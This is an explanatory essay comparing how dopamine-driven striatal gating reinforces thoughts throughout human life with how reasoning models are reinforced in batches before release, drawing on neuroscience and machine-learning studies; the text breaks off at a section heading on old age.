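# Lifelong Reinforcement of Thinking in Brains and Fixed Weights in Reasoning Models

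## What it means to reinforce a thought, and when the learning happens

In reinforcement learning, an action that leads to reward becomes more likely the next time a similar situation comes up. The action can be mental. For example, someone may decide to test a formula on a small number before trying to prove it, and how well that works can influence what they try next time. Artificial neural networks can learn in a comparable way, and developers use reinforcement learning to turn language models into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

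Brains adjust as rewards arrive during ordinary life, whereas reasoning models go through most of their reinforcement in large batches before release. Their developers then usually leave the weights unchanged until the next version.

### The same success in a person and in a model

Suppose a student has to find the sum of the first hundred odd numbers. Adding them up is tedious, so the student tries small cases and gets 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The sums are all squares, so the student guesses 100 squared, or 10,000, which matches the answer key.

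A reasoning model can write the same lines in its chain of thought, the text it generates as intermediate reasoning. *SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts the steps of such texts into eleven families of problem-solving moves from mathematics education, and "exploring particular cases" is one of its labels. This move is not always wise. In an example invented for the paper, a model is working out how many of 120 chickens and rabbits are rabbits if they have 328 legs in total. It writes down two equations, tries 0, 1 and 2 rabbits, drops that as too slow, and gets the answer by eliminating a variable. Learning when to try small cases is therefore more useful than learning the answer to any one problem.

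A minute later, the student still has the squares in working memory, the small amount of information a brain keeps active for current use. On the leading account, if the success was a pleasant surprise, the chemical messenger dopamine has also begun a slower change to synapses in the striatum, the input structure of a group of deep brain regions called the basal ganglia. The model has the whole exchange in its context window, the text it can use when producing the next word. If asked to add the first two hundred odd numbers, it will probably answer 40,000 directly, but its weights, the network's stored parameters, have not changed.

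By the next day the student's working memory holds other things. What remains is in the synapses, perhaps as a slightly stronger pull towards small cases, along with some memory of the episode. There is experimental evidence that people learn this sort of pull from reward. Hitchcock and Frank (2024), in *The Challenge of Learning Adaptive Mental Behavior*, showed participants an abstract image and two numbers, and let them find out by trial and error whether adding or subtracting was better rewarded for that image. The numbers changed on every trial, so participants had to learn the value of the operation itself. For comparison, the same participants learned to choose between letters at the top and bottom of the screen. In a second experiment the mental choice was between putting letters in alphabetical or reverse order, and the comparison was between numbers on one diagonal of the screen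 or the other. Across the two experiments, with 300 recruits, most people learned the mental choices less well than the matched ones, though a minority did better on the mental ones. The gap persisted in a later test phase without feedback, but that phase was part of the same task, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the learning lasts until the next day, let alone the next year.

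In a new conversation, the model has no recollection of the old one, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, unless it wrote itself a note. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives the example of a user who states a preference on a Tuesday. The model writes it down, and on Thursday the software inserts the note into a fresh context window before the user's first message. The software could insert a note reading "try small cases first" in the same way.

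After a year, the student's habit depends mostly on what happened in between. If trying small cases kept helping, many later rewards have added to the first one. If the student gave up mathematics, that afternoon may have left no detectable trace. By then, the developer may have replaced the model. Anthropic says its training data includes data that users allow it to use, so with permission, the conversation could become a tiny part of a successor's training data.

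Before a model's release, during training, a program checks its answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the steps in successful attempts become more probable. This adjustment is what reinforces a thought in a reasoning model, and its effect is visible in the text the model writes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the number of reflective words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000.

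Reinforcement strengthens some thoughts much more than others. *SAGE* (2026) counted keywords in correct solutions and found that reinforcement made explicitly setting up constraints much more common, while proof by contradiction stayed extremely rare under the standard algorithm. Song and colleagues compared successful solutions from four models before and after reinforcement learning. Each model's mix of moves overlapped heavily with its earlier mix, scoring between 1.2 and 1.5 on their overlap measure, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for pairs of unrelated models. This kind of reinforcement seems mainly to change how often a model uses moves it already had.

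### Activity, text and weights

Both the student and the model kept some of what they learned only while it was in view. Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, built a simulated brain circuit that clearly shows the division between what lasts and what doesn't. The network receives coloured bars one after another, each at its own angle. Later it receives one of the angles and must output the matching colour. During the delay, the colour exists only as continuing activity in the simulated prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead.

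Most incoming information never enters working memory. In the simulation, the striatum contains "Go" and "NoGo" units, and a group of prefrontal cells latches on to a colour only when Go outweighs NoGo. This process, called gating, controls whether a piece of information enters working memory, stays there, or guides the next step. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* describes a gate that opens to let new information in and closes to protect what is already there. Dopamine trains the gate by signalling the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. The synapses therefore store a policy for which things are worth holding, while the prefrontal activity holds one colour for one trial.

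Striatal gating is still a theory. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* used a powerful brain scanner and found no increase in striatal activity when the gate opened. This is evidence against the theory but does not refute it, because the researchers say their task does not fully capture the mechanism in the simulations.

Language models have a similar division, but their temporary side holds far more. The context window of a current flagship Claude model holds up to a million tokens, or word pieces, which Anthropic estimates is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The text in the window drives temporary activity in the network, and both are gone when the conversation ends. Notes saved outside the network, which are closest to a person's diary, have no effect until a program puts them back in the window.

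*Cortex* (2026) uses a "context gap" to measure what gets lost, comparing how well a model does with some material in the window and without it. A positive gap marks a memory failure, because the model can use the material but loses the benefit once it is gone. If the model does badly either way, the gap is close to zero, and the model may lack the ability. The model that jumps to 40,000 only while the first solution is in view has a positive gap. Whether its adaptation counts as continual learning is disputed, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that a fixed model with a temporary context does not qualify.

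### Three meanings of "online"

Researchers often describe reinforcement learning as "online", but the term alone doesn't specify when the learning happens, because it has at least three meanings and a system can fit only one of them.

In work on language models, "online" usually describes where the training data come from. Learning is online, or more clearly "on-policy", if the model learns from attempts generated by its current policy, meaning its present way of choosing what to write. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a matter of degree. The paper uses one copy of the model to generate answers and another for training, and varies the number of updates between synchronisations of the two. Synchronising after every update is fully online, synchronising after every 5, 10 or 100 updates is semi-online, and never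 synchronising after the start is offline.

Using an algorithm that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the researchers varied how often they synchronised the model generating the attempts with the model being trained. The starting model solved 47.4 percent of the Math500 mathematics problems. Offline training raised that to 53.7 percent, synchronising every 100 updates to 58.9, and synchronising at every update to 58.7. Training on somewhat stale attempts did no harm here, but the model trained only on the starting model's attempts scored about five points lower. No live users took part. The mathematics problems came from a dataset with reference answers, and for general instructions the researchers used prompts from old ChatGPT conversations and had another model score the replies.

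Elsewhere, "online" means that the learner updates as each experience arrives. The stricter term is "streaming". *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) notes that most algorithms called "online" also rely on a replay buffer, a store of past experiences that they sample repeatedly, whereas a streaming learner uses each experience once and discards it.

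Batches suit the hardware, but standard algorithms also rely on them to stay stable, which makes streaming hard for deep networks. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) limited three standard algorithms to storing a single experience. On 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, performance dropped close to random behaviour, even when the researchers picked the best of 30 settings for each task. A batch averages over many experiences, so one unusual reward has little effect; in a stream, no other experiences dilute that reward's effect on the weights. Their remedy rescales incoming signals, stabilises the network's internal signals and limits the size of every update. It often matches batch learning.

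Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual alternative to learning during real use "train-then-fix". TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program, learned by playing against itself, but its developer froze it for competition, so it did not learn from the games it played there.

Reasoning models mostly follow the same pattern. Their training is often on-policy, because algorithms such as GRPO, which scores each attempt against the average of its group, learn from the current model's own attempts. The updates come in batches, so the training is not streaming. Elsayed and colleagues list the post-training of language models among the applications where training finishes before deployment, so the models do not learn during use.

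| System | Learns from its current policy's attempts | Updates after each experience | Learns during real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training on answers generated beforehand | No | No | No |
| GRPO as Lanchantin and colleagues ran it | Yes | No | No |
| Cursor Tab, a code-completion product that Behdin and colleagues describe | Yes, with a new round every 1.5 to 2 hours | No | Yes |
| A robot running Elsayed and colleagues' streaming method | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a laboratory |
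| Dopamine-driven learning in the striatum | Yes | Yes, roughly | Yes |

Authors do not keep to these three meanings either. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) defines online reinforcement learning as updating parameters "directly in response to rewards" and gives GRPO as an example. Readers could easily conclude that every reward brings its own update. One table in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses "online" for reinforcement learning and "offline" for supervised learning, in which a model copies given answers. "Batch" can mean either a fixed dataset or, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) warns, repeated rounds that still collect new data.

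### Five properties of a learning mechanism

It is more useful to ask five separate questions of any mechanism that lets a brain or a model profit from experience.

- What triggers the update? In the striatum it is a surprise about reward, and in the training of a reasoning model it is the score from an automatic check. Text in a context window needs neither. It affects the next word whether or not anything went well, so a bad idea can shape what follows as readily as a good one.
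- How soon does the update follow the outcome? A context window takes in a result before the next word. Batch training has to wait until a whole group of attempts is complete and scored. Cursor Tab's cycle of an hour and a half or more is very quick for a commercial model and very slow for a brain.
- What does the update change: activity, text or weights? *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares methods by what they carry from one stage of experience to the next, which can be a rewritten prompt, a plain-text playbook, an added component or the full set of weights.
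- How long does the change last? It is tempting to read this off the previous answer, with weights as permanent and text as fleeting, but that often fails. One method in the same comparison changes weights for a single input and resets them before the next, while the playbook survives every stage. Brains blur the line further. As *What are the real problems of continual learning?* observes, changes at synapses can last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime.
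- Whose experience does it serve? A striatum learns from its owner's rewards and serves that owner. A saved note usually serves one user or one project. An update to a shared model reaches everybody who uses it, which is an enormous advantage over a brain, but it has to suit all of them at once, and the experience behind it may resemble none of theirs.

These questions about when and how learning happens assume only a loose likeness between gating a thought and generating one. In theory, the striatal gate chooses among candidates that are already present. A language model computes probabilities for the next token and produces one, and no part of it corresponds neatly to the striatum. Soni and Frank compare storage in their network to a system of keys and queries, which the attention layers of language models also use, but this is a resemblance between two pieces of software. Song and colleagues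 also caution that the written steps in a chain of thought may not reflect the computation inside the model. A training run that makes "let me check a small case" more frequent has therefore reinforced that sentence, and has probably, but not certainly, reinforced the reasoning it describes.

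## How reward changes which thoughts the striatum lets through

The most detailed theory of how reward trains the striatal gate is a computer model, PBWM (prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia working memory). Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank presented it in *Making working memory work* (2006) and have since extended it with Thomas Hazy. One of their aims was to avoid relying on a homunculus, a small person inside the head who makes the decisions. A theory in effect relies on one if it has the prefrontal cortex decide what to keep in mind without explaining how. In PBWM, the gate starts with little more than a bias towards letting new things in, and it learns the rest from dopamine.

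### One pass through the gate

The model is easiest to follow with a single green bar from the colour-and-angle task that Soni and Frank gave their network.

1. The cortex takes in a candidate. Cells in the upper layers of the simulated prefrontal cortex fire in a pattern that stands for green. The next bar will overwrite this pattern unless something locks it in. The model's prefrontal cortex consists of "stripes", which are clusters of interconnected cells, and each stripe can keep its content while its neighbours change theirs.
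2. The striatum weighs updating against holding. Each stripe has its own Go and NoGo cells in the striatum, which receive information about the bar's angle. How strongly they respond depends on their synapses, and therefore on past rewards.
3. The thalamus releases the update. The thalamus is a relay that excites the cortex, and the output cells of the basal ganglia normally keep it quiet. Go cells silence those output cells, which frees the thalamus. NoGo cells act through one more inhibitory step, so they have the opposite effect. If Go outweighs NoGo, activity loops between thalamus and cortex and switches on currents that keep the stripe firing. Green stays there until a later Go signal replaces it.
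4. An outcome follows. The network sees the angle alone and produces a colour. The closer the colour is to green, the larger the reward, and a colour that is too far off brings a penalty.
5. Dopamine adjusts the synapses that took part. If the reward is better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the Go synapses that were recently active. If it is worse, a dip strengthens the NoGo synapses, and the same update becomes less likely next time.

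In PBWM, the striatum opens the gate, and dopamine serves mainly as a teaching signal. In some other theories, dopamine opens the gate directly. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly object in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory* that dopamine spreads so widely through the prefrontal cortex that a burst would probably affect all of it at once. Someone adding numbers in their head has to replace the running total at every step without losing the goal. The basal ganglia can update selectively in this way because they connect to the frontal cortex through many parallel loops.

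### Letting a thought in and letting it act

Storing green and later using it are separate decisions, and PBWM has separate striatal cells for each. Input gating controls what enters working memory, and output gating controls which stored item influences the next step.

Frank and Badre (2011), in *Mechanisms of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Corticostriatal Circuits 1*, modelled a task that shows why the second gate is useful. People saw one of three shapes, at one of three orientations, in a frame of one of two colours, and learned by trial and error which of three keys to press. They could memorise all 18 combinations. But in one version, only the shape mattered when the frame was, say, red, and only the orientation when it was blue. A learner who notices this needs only three rules for shape, three for orientation, and the colour to choose which set to use. In the model, a region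 further forward in the frontal cortex holds the colour and influences the output gate for shape and orientation further back. The network can keep both features in memory and let only the relevant one reach the response.

For the student adding odd numbers, input gating would let the idea "try small cases" into working memory, and output gating would let that idea guide the next step instead of "add them all up". An idea can pass the first gate but not the second, as when someone remembers a good method but doesn't use it.

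Having two gates makes learning harder, because both learn from the same dopamine signal. Soni and Frank describe a network that stores a colour in its first stripe and then reads out the second. The answer is wrong, so dopamine dips, which punishes both the storage decision and the read-out. Working out which of several decisions to reward or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

Engineers have also separated the two decisions. Hazy and colleagues point to the long short-term memory network of 1997, in which one gate learns when to let information into a memory cell and another learns when to let it out. *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* describes PBWM as extending the idea to the brain, with the same basic operations selecting movements, which information to remember and which to use.

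### The three-factor rule

In the simplest theories of learning, a synapse changes when the cells on both sides of it are active together. This can't be enough for learning from reward, because cells are active together during bad decisions too. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review a family of rules that add a third factor. Joint activity of the two cells only leaves a short-lived mark on the synapse, the eligibility trace. The strength of the synapse changes if a signal such as dopamine arrives while the mark is still there. In its simplest form the rule is:

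weight change = learning rate × reward prediction error × eligibility trace

If any factor is zero, the weight doesn't change. This lets the brain broadcast one dopamine signal to many synapses but change only those that took part in the decision. The prediction error also sets the direction of the change, so a disappointing result pushes the weight down. Treating dopamine as a pure prediction error is a simplification. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* says only that dopamine activity appears to encode the error "at least in part".

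The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a gate opens with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), where *w* is the strength of Go minus the strength of NoGo. The gate starts at *w* = 0, so it opens 50 percent of the time. It lets an idea through, and a reward of 1 arrives one second later, when the trace has decayed from 1 to 0.37. The expected reward was 0.2, so the prediction error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, *w* rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.03, and the gate now opens 50.7 percent of the time.

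One success therefore does very little. Repetition adds to it, but by less each time, because the learner comes to expect the reward. Suppose that the expectation also moves a tenth of the way towards each reward, and that the idea keeps working:

| Success | Reward expected beforehand | Prediction error | Weight added | Chance of opening afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.030 | 50.7% |
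| 2nd | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.027 | 51.4% |
| 5th | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.019 | 53.0% |
| 10th | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.011 | 54.8% |
| 20th | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 56.5% |
| 50th | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 57.3% |

After fifty successes, the gate has almost stopped changing, but it is still far from certain to open. If the 51st attempt fails, the prediction error is about −1 and the weight drops by 0.037, which is more than the first success added. The failure also lowers the expectation, so the next success produces a larger prediction error and raises the weight more than it would have otherwise.

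The learning therefore slows when rewards become predictable and speeds up again when they become unpredictable. It needs no separate training phase. Similarly, in Soni and Frank's simulations, some Go weights kept growing after the network's behaviour had settled. They attributed this partly to imperfect performance, which kept producing prediction errors.

### How long a synapse remembers what it did

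The length of the trace affects which actions get credit for a reward. Gerstner and colleagues describe a baby who reaches for a bottle and gets it on the third try. Each try takes about a second. If the trace lasted much less than a second, it would be gone before the milk arrived. If it lasted much longer, the two failed reaches would get nearly as much credit as the successful one. Theorists had therefore predicted a trace of roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds for simple actions, but they had little direct evidence until Yagishita and colleagues (2014) tested the timing on single synapses in *A critical time window for dopamine actions*.

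The researchers worked with cells from the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Many of the synapses on these cells sit on spines, tiny bumps whose size is a good guide to the connection's strength. The researchers released the neurotransmitter glutamate at a spine to imitate an incoming signal, and immediately made the receiving cell fire three times. They did this ten times in one second. At various moments before, during or after that second, they used light to make dopamine fibres release a burst of dopamine lasting about 0.3 seconds. After 15 trials, they measured the spine.

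Dopamine worked best when it began about 0.6 seconds after the start of the pairing, and it still had a visible effect at 2 seconds. It had no effect at 5 seconds, or when it came a second before the pairing started. The electrical response at the synapse grew along with the spine, so the connection had become stronger. Dopamine could activate an enzyme called protein kinase A only at the right moment, because other enzymes in the cell's thin branches quickly broke down the chemical messenger that protein kinase A depends on. This seems to be why the window is so narrow.

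Kasai, Iino and colleagues, from the same group, report in *Dopamine actions on the dendritic spines for reward and aversive learning* that the pairing did not enlarge spines when dopamine cells fired only at their baseline rate. This supports the idea that the synapse responds to a burst, as the prediction-error theory requires.

The experiment is strong evidence for a trace of about a second, but it has limits. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) specifies that the effect was in cells with D1 dopamine receptors, which correspond to the model's Go cells, so the experiment did not test the NoGo half of the theory. The researchers also produced every signal artificially, and no animal earned a reward. According to NeuWrite West's *Why Treats Come After Training*, the enlargement lasted up to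 around an hour in most recordings, which is long compared with the trace but provides little evidence about habits that last for years.

Other parts of the brain have longer traces. Gerstner and colleagues describe experiments in the cortex in which noradrenaline could still strengthen a synapse 5 seconds after the pairing, but not after 10. In the hippocampus, which is important for memories of events, dopamine still had this effect after a minute. The limit of a second or two was found in the striatum, and other regions could connect an action to a later reward in their own ways.

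More recent models add conditions to the rule. In Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Basal ganglia*, an online textbook chapter that cites work up to 2025, the strength of the trace also depends on acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, which marks new or important events. In the chapter's model, patches of striatal cells that inhibit dopamine cells also reduce the credit for actions that the circuit already expects to succeed, so different parts of the striatum can have somewhat different prediction errors. These additions help the simulated network learn longer sequences of actions, but that doesn't show that real synapses follow the same equations.

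### Rewards that come too late

A second or two is long enough for learning to grab a bottle, but the reward for a useful thought often comes much later. If the student checks the answer a minute after thinking of small cases, a trace that shrinks to 37% of its size every second will have almost completely disappeared.

The standard solution is to learn from predictions of reward as well as from reward itself. If a certain state of mind has often led to success, reaching that state is already good news, and dopamine can respond straight away. In temporal difference learning, the best-known version of this idea, the prediction error is the reward received now, plus the reward expected from here on, minus the reward expected a moment ago. (Many versions also discount future rewards slightly.)

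To continue with illustrative numbers, suppose the student expects a reward of 0.2 from a problem like this, but 0.7 once "try small cases" is in mind. When the idea gets through the gate, no reward has arrived, but the prediction error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The trace is fresh, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight rises by about 0.05, which reinforces the thought before the student writes anything down. The expectation of 0.7 has to come from earlier experience. The student first learns to expect reward from the last step before it, then from the step before that, and gradually from earlier steps.

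PBWM likewise strengthens gating decisions to the extent that the contents they put into the prefrontal cortex predict reward. Its fuller versions calculate the prediction error with PVLV ("primary value, learned value"), an algorithm its developers consider closer to the biology than temporal difference learning. With either algorithm, a wrong prediction of reward also drives learning, so an idea that only seems promising can gain strength for a while.

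Recordings from rats in a T-shaped maze, discussed in the textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, provide some evidence against a simple backward chain. A click signaled the start of each trial, a second sound indicated whether to turn left or right, and food was at the end of the correct arm. Some cells in the lower, inner part of the striatum fired at the click throughout training, others fired around the reward, and none responded to the second sound. According to the textbook, temporal difference learning predicts that activity will move back from the second sound to the click as the rat learns. The recordings came from striatal cells, not dopamine cells, so they are only indirect evidence about prediction errors.

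The textbook suggests that the rat chooses a plan at the click and keeps it active until the outcome, and that a tag on the synapse lasts just as long. This would remove the need for a chain of predictions, but the tag would have to outlast the window that Yagishita and colleagues measured. The problem hardly arises in Soni and Frank's simulation, because each item takes only 100 simulated milliseconds, so four colours and a question take half a second.

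### Learning when to merge two memories

A gate can learn when to open, and Soni and Frank asked whether reward could also teach a network when it is worth merging items in memory, which is called chunking. For example, someone shopping for milk, cheese, bread, oranges and bananas can remember "dairy, bread, fruit" instead, which takes up less room but loses some detail.

The basic network has two stripes. One receives each colour unchanged. The other receives it through a layer that pulls a new colour towards a similar one already in memory, so that two blues may become a single in-between blue. The merged version is less precise, but it leaves the other stripe free for, say, red. How close two colours must be to merge is fixed. The network learns through dopamine where to store colours and which stripe to read, while a separate error-correcting rule teaches it to produce the right colours.

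The researchers trained at least 80 copies of each network from different random starting points, for 50,000 trials each, with up to two, three or four colours to remember. With two colours, the gate came to favour the exact stripe slightly. With three, it favoured the merging stripe, and with four, this bias appeared earlier and was stronger. The pattern of rewards alone produced this change in strategy as the task got harder.

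Networks that couldn't merge colours did worse than their lack of space would explain. Given two stripes and three or four colours, they sometimes left a stripe empty, which Soni and Frank call "giving up". This happened because the networks were bound to fail when asked about a colour they had no room for, and each failure also punished the decisions that had stored the other colours correctly.

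Adding stripes didn't solve the problem. A network with eight stripes and no merging guessed slightly less often than a merging network with two, but it didn't recall the exact colour more often. It read out an average of 2.53 stripes at once, compared with 1.08 for the two-stripe networks, so its answers were often a blend. Each extra stripe also adds decisions that might deserve credit for a reward. People can hold only about three or four items in mind, although the prefrontal cortex has vastly more stripes than that. Soni and Frank suggest that the limit may come from the difficulty of learning to manage the stripes. They call this idea "provocative if somewhat speculative", which seems fair for a result from a small simulation.

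Soni and Frank also varied how strongly dopamine bursts and dips affected the network. With two colours, it did best when the two were about equally strong. With three or four, successes were rarer, and it did best when bursts were somewhat stronger, which helped it learn more from the rare rewards. When dips were much stronger than bursts, even the merging network failed to use both stripes properly. Soni and Frank think this could help explain working memory problems in Parkinson's disease, ADHD and schizophrenia, which involve altered dopamine signals in the striatum. This is still a hypothesis, because the study included no patients.

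Another weakness of the comparison with people is that the network starts from random weights and needs thousands of trials, whereas people can do the task almost immediately after someone explains it. Soni and Frank answer that people acquire a general gating policy as they grow up and later only fine-tune it. They cite an earlier experiment in which, as people received reward feedback, they adjusted how much they merged from one trial to the next. This is consistent with fine-tuning but doesn't show that the striatum was responsible.

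### From synapses to thoughts

The direct evidence about synapses comes mostly from animals, and much of the behaviour researchers have linked to it is simple, such as reaching for something or turning left. The claim that the same process reinforces thoughts is an inference from the similar wiring of the loops for movement and thinking, and from computer models, brain imaging and drug studies.

Frank and Badre cite evidence that damage to the basal ganglia or the prefrontal cortex affects selection and learning, that imaging studies find related activity in both regions, and that dopamine drugs change how people with Parkinson's disease learn. Genetic differences in striatal dopamine are also associated with differences in learning among healthy young people. Soni and Frank cite rodent experiments in which interfering with the striatum or thalamus disrupted the maintenance and switching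 of working memory. These studies are good evidence that the circuit helps control working memory, but they don't show that a particular reward strengthened the synapses behind a particular thought.

Behavioural studies leave a similar gap, because people's responses don't show where in the brain the gate is. *Cognitive Control of Working Memory* fitted models to such responses, and its results are consistent with a gate that stays closed by default and opens for updates. Imaging can help locate the gate, but the results are mixed. Soni and Frank cite studies that link the basal ganglia both to filtering what enters working memory and to selecting among what is already there, whereas the 7T MRI study found no extra striatal activity when the gate opened.

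Recordings from the thalamus raise a more basic difficulty. If the output cells of the basal ganglia inhibit the thalamus, its activity should rise when theirs falls. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience describes a 2020 study that recorded from both at once during a reaching task. Their activity usually moved in the same direction, and the output cells tended to change after the thalamus, too late to have released it. Yet stimulating the output cells directly does strongly inhibit the thalamus.

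The textbook's explanation is that the reaching movement was already thoroughly practised. Other studies have found that the basal ganglia influence the thalamus less as learning goes on, and that animals can sometimes perform a learned movement without the basal ganglia. If thoughts work the same way, the striatum would matter most while a way of thinking is new, and the cortex could later carry it out with less help. A well-practised thinker might then show little striatal gating even though dopamine had trained the habit.

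## How far this learning continues through adult life

If the striatum matters most while a way of thinking is new, it might do most of its work on thoughts before adulthood. Soni and Frank similarly suggest that adults only fine-tune their gating policy. The claim that the gate keeps learning throughout life therefore needs evidence from adults, including older ones.

### Adults learning which mental operation pays

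Hitchcock and Frank's experiments, which rewarded people for mental operations such as adding or subtracting, come closest to a direct test. The participants were 18 to 65 years old, with an average age of about 37. Each had 320 trials with feedback, choosing between mental operations in half of them and between positions on the screen in the other half. With the easier images, the better action won money or avoided a loss 90 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the worse action. With the harder images, the figures were 40 and 10 percent. Both kinds of choice had the same odds and required the same amount of typing.

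Hitchcock and Frank analysed 125 of the 150 recruits in the first experiment and 138 of 150 in the second. They left out anyone who did no better than chance on the easier images or who chose the same action at least 50 times in a row. This is a sensible precaution with paid online volunteers, but we can't use the results to estimate how many adults fail to learn at all.

Among those who remained, the estimated shortfall in accuracy on mental choices was at least twice as large in the later test without feedback as during learning (0.46 against 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.35 against 0.17 in the second, in log-odds). Harder learning didn't improve retention here, although it sometimes does. Between 33 and 39 percent of people did better on the mental choices, depending on the experiment and the phase. Hitchcock and Frank couldn't determine how much of this variation was noise.

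To find out what went wrong, they compared ten models of how people might learn the task. In the best one, people learn a value for each action with each image, and every value except that of the action just taken slips back towards its starting point:

next value = (1 − φ) × current value + φ × starting value

In the second experiment, the typical φ was 0.20 for mental choices and 0.16 for choices of position. Each block mixed four images, so about three other trials came between two appearances of the same one. By then, a typical person would still have 51 percent (0.8³) of what they had learned about a mental choice, compared with 59 percent (0.84³) for a choice of position. The first experiment gave a smaller difference, 0.16 against 0.13, which was not quite statistically significant. The estimates are also imprecise. When the researchers tested their method on simulated people with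 known φ, it got the direction of the difference right only 71 percent of the time.

Hitchcock and Frank interpret the faster fading as a sign of poor credit assignment. A person busy subtracting may not link the reward clearly to the decision to subtract. This is plausible, but φ measures how quickly values fade, not which decision received the credit. They also mention simpler explanations, such as the extra time a mental operation takes and the lack of any sight or sensation to mark it as an action.

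### Five weeks of updating practice

Longer training studies have looked at the striatum itself. Many use a letter-memory task, in which letters appear one at a time, the sequence stops without warning, and the person reports the last four. The person has to drop the oldest letter each time a new one appears, so the task uses the gate constantly.

Dahlin and colleagues (2008) gave five weeks of this kind of practice to people aged 20 to 30 and people over 65. According to a press release on the science news service idw, performance improved on the trained task and on one of two untrained tasks, and both tasks that improved activated the striatum. The untrained task that improved was the "n-back", in which people judge whether an item matches the one shown a certain number of steps earlier. Transfer was weaker in the older group, which Dahlin and colleagues attributed to age-related changes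 in the striatum.

In a later study, *Effects of Working-Memory Training on Striatal Dopamine Release*, Bäckman, Nyberg and colleagues (2011) measured dopamine by scanning people before and after the same training. They used raclopride, a radioactive tracer that attaches to D2 dopamine receptors. Dopamine competes with raclopride for these receptors, so less tracer binding implies more dopamine. The letter task released dopamine in the striatum before training, and it released more afterwards. BioSpace's *Brain Training Increases Dopamine Release* reports that ten young Finnish men trained for 45 minutes three times a week. The trained men also improved on an updating task they hadn't practised. One of the researchers said in a statement from Karolinska Institutet (2011) that this suggested training had "improved working memory generally".

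Some of the same researchers later repeated the experiment, and the results weakened that conclusion. In *Increased dopamine release after working-memory updating training*, Bäckman, Waris and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 28 male students to five weeks of training or to no training. This time they also scanned the students during the untrained 3-back task.

| Accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
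| Letter memory, trained group | 52% | 83% |
| Letter memory, control group | 48% | 56% |
| 3-back, trained group | 75% | 86% |
| 3-back, control group | 79% | 91% |

The trained group improved far more on letter memory, but both groups gained about 12 points on the 3-back, so the training had no visible effect on that task. Dopamine release still rose during both tasks in the trained group. Bäckman and colleagues suggest that extra dopamine may be necessary for transfer but not sufficient. They also point out that people were already good at the 3-back, which left little room for improvement.

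The two dopamine studies trained only 24 people in total, all young men. The 2017 study found an increase in the same half of the striatum as the 2011 study, but at a different location, and there was only a trend toward an increase at the original one. The control group did nothing between scans, so motivation or familiarity could explain some of the difference. Even a perfect replication would show only that the trained brain releases more dopamine during the task, not that the gate's synapses have changed.

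Bäckman and colleagues summarise several reviews which found that people get better at what they practise, but that gains in reasoning or intelligence are small or absent, and gains on other working memory tasks are limited. *Transfer after Dual n-Back Training Depends on Striatal Activation Change* (2016) fits this pattern. Its participants practised with sights and sounds at the same time, and this helped them with a new updating task that also combined the two. Adults can retrain the gate for one kind of material, but this seems to do little for the rest of their thinking.

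### Carrying a gating policy into a new task

People might transfer more if they learned a policy for when to open the gate, which could apply to any material. Bhandari and Badre (2018) designed a task to test this, and Sabah, Meiran and Dreisbach later used it for training in *Examining the Trainability and Transferability of Working-Memory Gating Policies* (2021). Participants see a number, a letter and a symbol, one after another. If the number is 11, only the letter matters, and if it is 53, only the symbol does. When the number comes first, participants can use it to keep the irrelevant item out of working memory, which is input gating. When it comes last, they must let both items in and then choose between them, which is output gating.

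Bhandari and Badre found that people carried the policy they had practised into new versions of the task, whether or not the order changed. Transfer to a changed order is good evidence that they had learned a policy and not just responses to particular letters, although a policy that suits one order may not help with another.

Sabah and her co-authors looked for effects on less similar tasks. They gave 80 students six blocks of 48 trials, with the number always first for half of the students and always last for the other half. Afterwards, the number-first group improved more at switching between two ways of sorting pictures (by whether the thing shown can fly, or by whether it is alive). A cue before each picture indicated which rule to use, so learning to use early cues well could well have helped. However, Sabah and colleagues advise caution because this group had been slower at the sorting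 task to begin with and so had more room to improve. A second test, in which people had to respond differently to an X if it followed an A, showed no difference between the groups. The policies people learn in an hour seem to transfer to closely related tasks, and perhaps to slightly less similar ones.

### Weaker prediction errors in old age

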